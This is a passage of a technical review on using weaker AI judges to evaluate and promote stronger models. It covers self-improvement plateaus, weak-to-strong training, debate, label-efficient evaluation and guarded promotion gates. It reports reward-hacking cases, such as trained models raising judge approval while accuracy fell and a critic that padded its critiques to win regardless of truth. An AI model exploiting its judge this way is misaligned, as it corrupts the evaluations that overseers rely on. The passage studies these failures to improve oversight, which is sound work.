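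The experiments still show an early plateau. Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models, each of which judged its own answers with its latest parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. After one round, the two smaller models were more accurate than filtering could explain, but only because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

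The models also lost variety. With more rounds, they became more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts at a problem, but less likely to find one in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge could not recognise rare right answers, so training removed them. Later rounds then had less to select from, and even a better judge could not bring those answers back. Majority-vote training can reduce variety even further, until the model gives the same answer to every question.

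### Equations for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the plateau with two equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v its uncertainty about the best answer that it can select from several. Lower values count as better. The gap between them drives both:

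dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

where E grows with the gap U_s − U_v. If α is larger than β, ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones and the gap closes exponentially. Both then level off.

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.8, α is twice β, and progress stops only when the gap between them is zero. U_s then falls by 0.4 while U_v falls by 0.2, and both stop at 0.6. The model's ordinary answers are then better than the ones its judge could select at the start. If the judge's level were fixed, with β = 0, U_s would stop at 0.8. In these equations, a model can pass its judge's starting level only if the judge improves too, and it never passes the judge's current level.

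A larger initial gap leads to a better final level. Help from an outside judge also improves the final level, and Sun and colleagues found that when this help is limited, its timing during training hardly matters. Measurements on several models followed the predicted exponential curves quite closely.

The plateau follows from the assumption that α is larger than β, so the equations describe the plateau more than they explain it. They also measure ability by the model's certainty, so a model that has become certain of wrong answers would count as highly capable, as Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed models would.

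### Weak-to-strong generalization

Training on a weaker model's labels can also produce a model better than its judge. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. Their measure of success is

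gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher).

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think that the student already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training and that the teacher's labels only show which task to perform. This is close to sharpening, with the teacher indicating the direction.

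On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost none when it was very small. Having each student teach the next larger model, in several small steps, worked better than one large step. Weak supervision helped least with reward modelling, in which the student learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, which is the one a judge performs in a gate.

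Longer training can undo the gains because the student also learns its teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment takes true labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually destroyed the student's advantage. More verdicts, by contrast, make a gate's result more reliable.

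Theory gives similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that imitates its teacher perfectly may gain nothing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a more informative teacher helps, but cannot make up for pre-training that did not give the student the necessary structure.

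### Filtering the teacher's labels

More recent methods recover much more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. The student then learns only from the labels predicted most likely to be correct. The table shows accuracy for two pairs of Qwen3 models.

| Model and training | Knowledge questions | Competition mathematics |
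|---|---|---|
| Teacher (0.6B for knowledge, 1.7B for mathematics) | 52.6% | 4.3% |
| Student before training (14B and 8B) | 79.4% | 18.9% |
| Student, unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 26.0% |
| Student, filtered labels | 87.1% | 26.6% |
| Student, true labels | 87.0% | 27.4% |

The filtered labels were almost as useful as true ones. But both students were better than their teachers before any training, so finishing ahead of the teacher does not by itself show that training helped. On the knowledge questions, the untrained student would already have recovered 78% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student. Most of that improvement occurred even without the filter, which added about one point in each of these cases.

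The filter also needs true labels, though not for the task the student trains on. For the knowledge questions, the researchers trained the filter on a different multiple-choice test. It worked on new tests in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. When each student became the teacher of the next, the gains compounded, but the chain still relied on an outside measure through the filter.

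In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a model to predict preferences between chat answers, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the gap. The agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days, whereas two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days with existing methods.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score based on the true labels each time. Those labels therefore determined which training method survived, though they did not train the student directly. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

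### Accuracy alone does not decide

A weak judge's accuracy does not determine what a student learns from it. Li and Cai (2026) work this out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for simple students that learn a linear function of the labels and aim for a small squared error. Training removes the errors that the student can't represent, and the student inherits the rest. Two sets of supervisors with the same average error of 5 can therefore produce students with different errors, 3 and 6.

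In another of their examples, u, z and v are independent and each is either 1 or −1. A supervisor gives the label 2u + z + v, and a student that can use only u and z learns 2u + z. If the truth is ½u + v, the student is worse than the supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the student is better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The inputs, the labels and the trained student are the same in both cases.

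Distinguishing these two cases takes a few true labels; no amount of unlabelled data is enough. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and how their students differ, not on the complexity of the student. Real language models are not linear, but the example shows that a judge's verdicts are not always enough to tell whether a model has surpassed it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related result for language models, in which gains depend on both accuracy and how well the supervisor and student complement each other.

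### Would the teacher promote its student?

These results concern training on a weak judge's labels, but a gate that uses the same judge might reject the better student. Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. Student A copies the teacher exactly, so it is also right on 60%. Student B is right on 80%, and its mistakes are independent of the teacher's. On average, the students disagree on 44 of every 100 questions, and B is right on 32 of those 44. If the teacher judges by its own opinion, it prefers A's answer on all 44.

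On these questions the teacher's q is 12/44, or 27%, even though it is right on 60% of all questions. A shares all of the teacher's errors, so they never cancel out, and a million comparisons would give the same result as a thousand. A judge that can recognise a good argument for an answer it had rejected would do better.

The example is extreme, but students pick up some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. The confidence term reduced this agreement, mostly on questions the teachers got wrong. That made the students more accurate, but a gate that used the teachers' answers would have counted the disagreement against them.

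### Where models have passed their judges

The evidence that selection can take a model past its judge is strongest for problem solving. Student models have outperformed weaker teachers on classification tasks, chess puzzles, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. Rentschler and Roberts' model, which was rewarded by its own verdicts, also ended up solving far more school mathematics problems than its judge could at the start. In most of these cases, the model probably had much of the ability already. Filtering a model's own answers did little for open trivia questions, where a model that lacks the fact cannot work it out.

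There is much less evidence that a model can surpass its judge at marking. Preference prediction is the most direct test, because the student becomes a judge. On this task, students recovered little of the gap until agents with access to true scores searched for a better method, and that success did not carry over to production.

A gate relies on its judge's ability to rank, and none of these studies tested that ability over a long run. A suitable experiment would have one fixed, weak judge choose between successive versions of a model that all solve more tasks than the judge does, and would check each promotion against an anchor. Successive versions differ on few tasks, and those may be the tasks on which the judge is least reliable.

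## Support and outside checks for a weak judge

Developers whose judge is weaker than the models it compares can try to make judging easier, for example by having another model point out errors, or they can try to check the verdicts against facts that do not depend on the judge.

### Debate as self-play

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to make judging easier. Two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One copy's win is the other's loss, and both learn by self-play. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge can get right answers to questions far beyond their own ability.

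Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, which is more than the judge has time to count. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is also wrong, and the opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

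A novice at Go can't tell which of two moves is better, but can count the score once strong players have finished the game. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. But a debate about an essay or a research proposal may end in a claim that the judge assesses incorrectly, and no rule will correct the mistake.

In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them, which gave the honest debater an advantage it would lack in ordinary arguments.

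### People and models as judges of debates

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the human judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only slightly better than guessing between the two claims. Accuracy did not improve in a consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer.

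Model judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement. Discussion among several judges did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

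Consultancy may be an unfairly weak comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier studies found consultancy less accurate than debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A developer would not normally ask a model to argue this way.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model also says whether it agrees, and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

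| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt. In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted wrong solutions less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique was enough, because further rounds of argument hardly changed any verdicts.

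In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also mostly stopped checking for themselves. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest of the verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A developer can test a critic in advance by comparing its accuracy with the judge's, but this requires problems with known answers.

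### When the debaters train to win

In those experiments, the debaters did not train against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver was rewarded with the share of votes in its favour, and the critic with the rest.

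Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. The stability was a greater benefit than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

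The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained on debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

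The main objection to debate as a substitute for the rules of a game is that both sides train to win, and the judge still decides who wins. If false objections persuade the judge more often than true ones, self-play will teach the critic to make false objections. Debate can make the judge err less often, but it provides no separate way to find out which verdicts were wrong.

Prover-verifier games have a similar limitation. As Elasky and colleagues describe them, developers repeatedly train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, can evaluate. The training makes the prover's reasoning easier to follow, but a clear argument can still have a false conclusion.

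### What the judge needs to see

A judge may also lack the material it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that said it could not determine the cost of adding a floor to a house from the passages it had retrieved. A judge given only this answer, which looked suitably cautious, approved it three times. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a price range in one of them.

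On one set of documents, showing the source to three judges raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%, where 50% is chance. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, so giving a judge the source was a cheaper way to improve accuracy than buying a better judge. Showing only the part of the source closest to the claims, about a tenth of it, provided nearly all the benefit.

Feedback from an uninformed judge can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required format. The answers met 84% of the constraints before revision. When the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task, the share fell to 70%. It was 87% when the model tried again without feedback, and 90% when a program listed the constraints the answers had failed to meet.

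### How many true labels a judge can replace

The program's list is an example of the other remedy, an outside check. Such checks include tests that weren't used in training, answers that experts verify, and results from actual use. These true labels are usually much more expensive than a judge's verdicts, so developers would like to collect only a few and have the judge evaluate the remaining cases.

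Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much this can save. Suppose that true labels are available for n of a model's answers, and judge verdicts for those and many more. A natural estimate of the model's accuracy is

average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (true label − verdict) on the labelled ones.

The second part measures the judge's bias and removes it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. In its best form, which gives the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor, the n labels are worth at most

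n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data, even with unlimited verdicts.

They then show that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so such a judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the table shows how many labels with a judge are as informative as 1,000 labels without one.

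| Judge | Correct verdicts | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about 20% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 80% | 0.26 | 735 |
| Rejects 25% of right answers, accepts no wrong ones | 80% | 0.38 | 625 |
| Wrong about 5% of right and 5% of wrong answers | 95% | 0.73 | 268 |

The limit of one half applies to the first two judges but not to the third, whose verdicts are right more often than the model's answers. The theorem behind the limit assumes that judging is no easier than doing the task, which is false for many programming problems and most proofs. It also assumes randomly chosen labels, right-or-wrong scores and an unbiased estimate. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

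For a match between two similar versions, the savings can be even smaller. If every comparison has a true winner and each version wins about half of them, a judge that is right with probability q has ρ = 2q − 1. With q = 0.6, the judge saves 4% of the labels. To save half, it must be right about 85% of the time.

The earlier calculation that 10,000 verdicts from such a judge can reveal a 10-point improvement assumed that the judge's errors favoured neither version. Checking this assumption takes nearly as many labels as measuring the improvement directly.

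### Correcting an imperfect judge

One way around the theorem is to accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a few human labels to estimate plausible ranges for the judge's two error rates. It then keeps the error rates within those ranges while finding the model failure rate that best explains all the labels and verdicts. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Using separate ranges for verdicts of different confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 43% more labels, which is useful but would not greatly change the overall cost of an evaluation.

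Another method estimates the judge's error rates once and reuses them for every new model. With the notation used earlier for Zhou's bound, where P is the pass rate, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right ones that it rejects, the corrected accuracy is

a = (P − f) / (1 − m − f).

This saves labels only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Suppose f is 30% and m is 10% for the incumbent, and both versions are right 60% of the time. If the challenger writes more convincingly, so that the judge accepts 50% of its wrong answers, its pass rate is 74%. The formula with the incumbent's error rates then gives the challenger an accuracy of 73%, so it appears 13 points better than the incumbent when the two are equally accurate.

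*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did much better on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Developers therefore need new labels for each challenger, and even then a judge this poor can distort the result.

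Correcting a weak judge may still cost less than using a better one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap judge was better value than paying for a leading model for finding the best few items in a set, although the leading model found all of them for about 42 cents.

### Deterministic guardrails

Some outside checks need no labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rewrites the instructions of language-model agents, mostly for reviewing contracts. In an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality, a rewrite replaced all the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, so the gate promoted the broken instructions.

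In the later system, models still propose and review changes, but fixed rules can overrule them:

- The agents under test work in an isolated environment without access to stored answers.
- No agent can both propose a change and apply it.
- Before a model reviews a change, a program checks that the software can still read the new instructions, that they ask for the same output format and do not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and that the change stays within set numbers of edits and added examples. A failure is final.
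- After a change, the system runs the tests again and undoes the change if the score falls. It also keeps some test cases hidden from the agents that propose changes.
- Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of tasks, these rules intervened 13 times. Six interventions undid changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others enforced a stricter limit on examples than the one in the proposing model's instructions, so they are weak evidence that the rules stopped harmful changes.

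The evidence that the system improves its agents is weaker. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 hidden ones. Each result comes from a single run, and repeating an unchanged test could shift the result by one case. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and no comparison run tested the system without its guardrails.

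Fixed rules also cannot detect a wrong label. In one case, a fault in importing human feedback marked a contract that lacked required tax clauses as acceptable, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### A gate with cheap verdicts and fresh labels

These checks can be combined into one gate:

1. A program rejects any challenger that produces unreadable output, breaks existing tests or passes an impossible case.
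2. A judge compares the remaining challengers with the incumbent and several older versions. The developer picks one challenger for the next step.
3. The chosen challenger and the incumbent answer 10,400 new prompts. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. For 400 of the prompts, chosen at random, experts or hidden tests also establish whether each answer is right.
4. If the challenger passes, a small share of users get it first, and the developer watches results that played no part in its training.

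In step 3, let t be 1 if only the challenger is right on a prompt, −1 if only the incumbent is, and 0 otherwise. Let j be the judge's verdict on the same scale, with 0 for a tie. The estimated gain in accuracy is

D = (average t on the 400) + λ × (average j on the other 10,000 − average j on the 400).

The weight λ comes from earlier labelled comparisons. If the judge favours the challenger's style, both averages of j rise by about the same amount and the bias largely cancels out, so the judge doesn't have to be perfectly unbiased. A useless judge does no harm if λ is close to zero, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on the labels.

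Suppose that on 20% of prompts exactly one version is right, and that the judge picks that version 90% of the time. The developer promotes the challenger if D is more than two standard errors above zero, so an equally good challenger passes about 2% of the time. The table shows what the judge adds.

| Evidence | Lead required | Chance of promoting a true 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labelled prompts only | 4.5 points | 59% |
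| With a judge that always picks a winner | 4.2 points | 65% |
| With a judge that calls 80% of equally correct pairs a tie | 3.6 points | 78% |

The last two judges are equally accurate when only one answer is right. The judge that always picks a winner is less useful because its arbitrary choices between equally correct answers add noise. Allowing ties requires nothing extra and makes more difference here than adding a judge that can't declare ties.

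The judge is also the cheap part. At the prices in Feng and colleagues' study, comparing 10,400 pairs in both orders would cost less than $10, not counting the cost of writing the answers. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, the 800 labels take 133 hours. The parts have different weaknesses as well as different costs:

| Part | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
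| Mechanical checks | Broken output, known faults, some cheating | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for | Almost nothing per test |
| Judge comparisons | Large differences in quality, once corrected for bias | Errors that the judge cannot see | A few dollars |
| Fresh true labels | Judge bias and false improvements | Rare failures, and errors by the experts | Days or weeks of expert time |
| Results from use | Problems that the prompts did not cover | Harm that users neither notice nor report | Delay, and some risk to users |

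Expert labels for essays and research proposals are themselves opinions. They are a useful check only if the experts have more time or information than the judge, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved many wrong answers in good faith. For proposals, a few completed experiments may be more useful than many reviews.

The developer must use each set of labels for only one decision. Reusing the prompts would let an incumbent that did well on them by luck keep that advantage, as in Hu and Tang's loops. If the developer uses the results to improve the next challenger, that challenger may also be fitted to those 400 prompts instead of the task. The old labels also show only how the judge erred on earlier answers, and it may err very differently on the new challenger's answers.

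Even with fresh labels, the risk of a false promotion adds up over a run, as it does with PACE. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 useless challengers, the developer would need to raise the required lead from 3.6 to about 5.1 points. A true 5-point gain would then pass slightly less than half the time. More labels per test would restore the gate's sensitivity but cost more.

The developer can reuse labels to set λ, recalibrate the judge or train the next challenger, as long as it uses new labels to decide whether that challenger replaces the incumbent.
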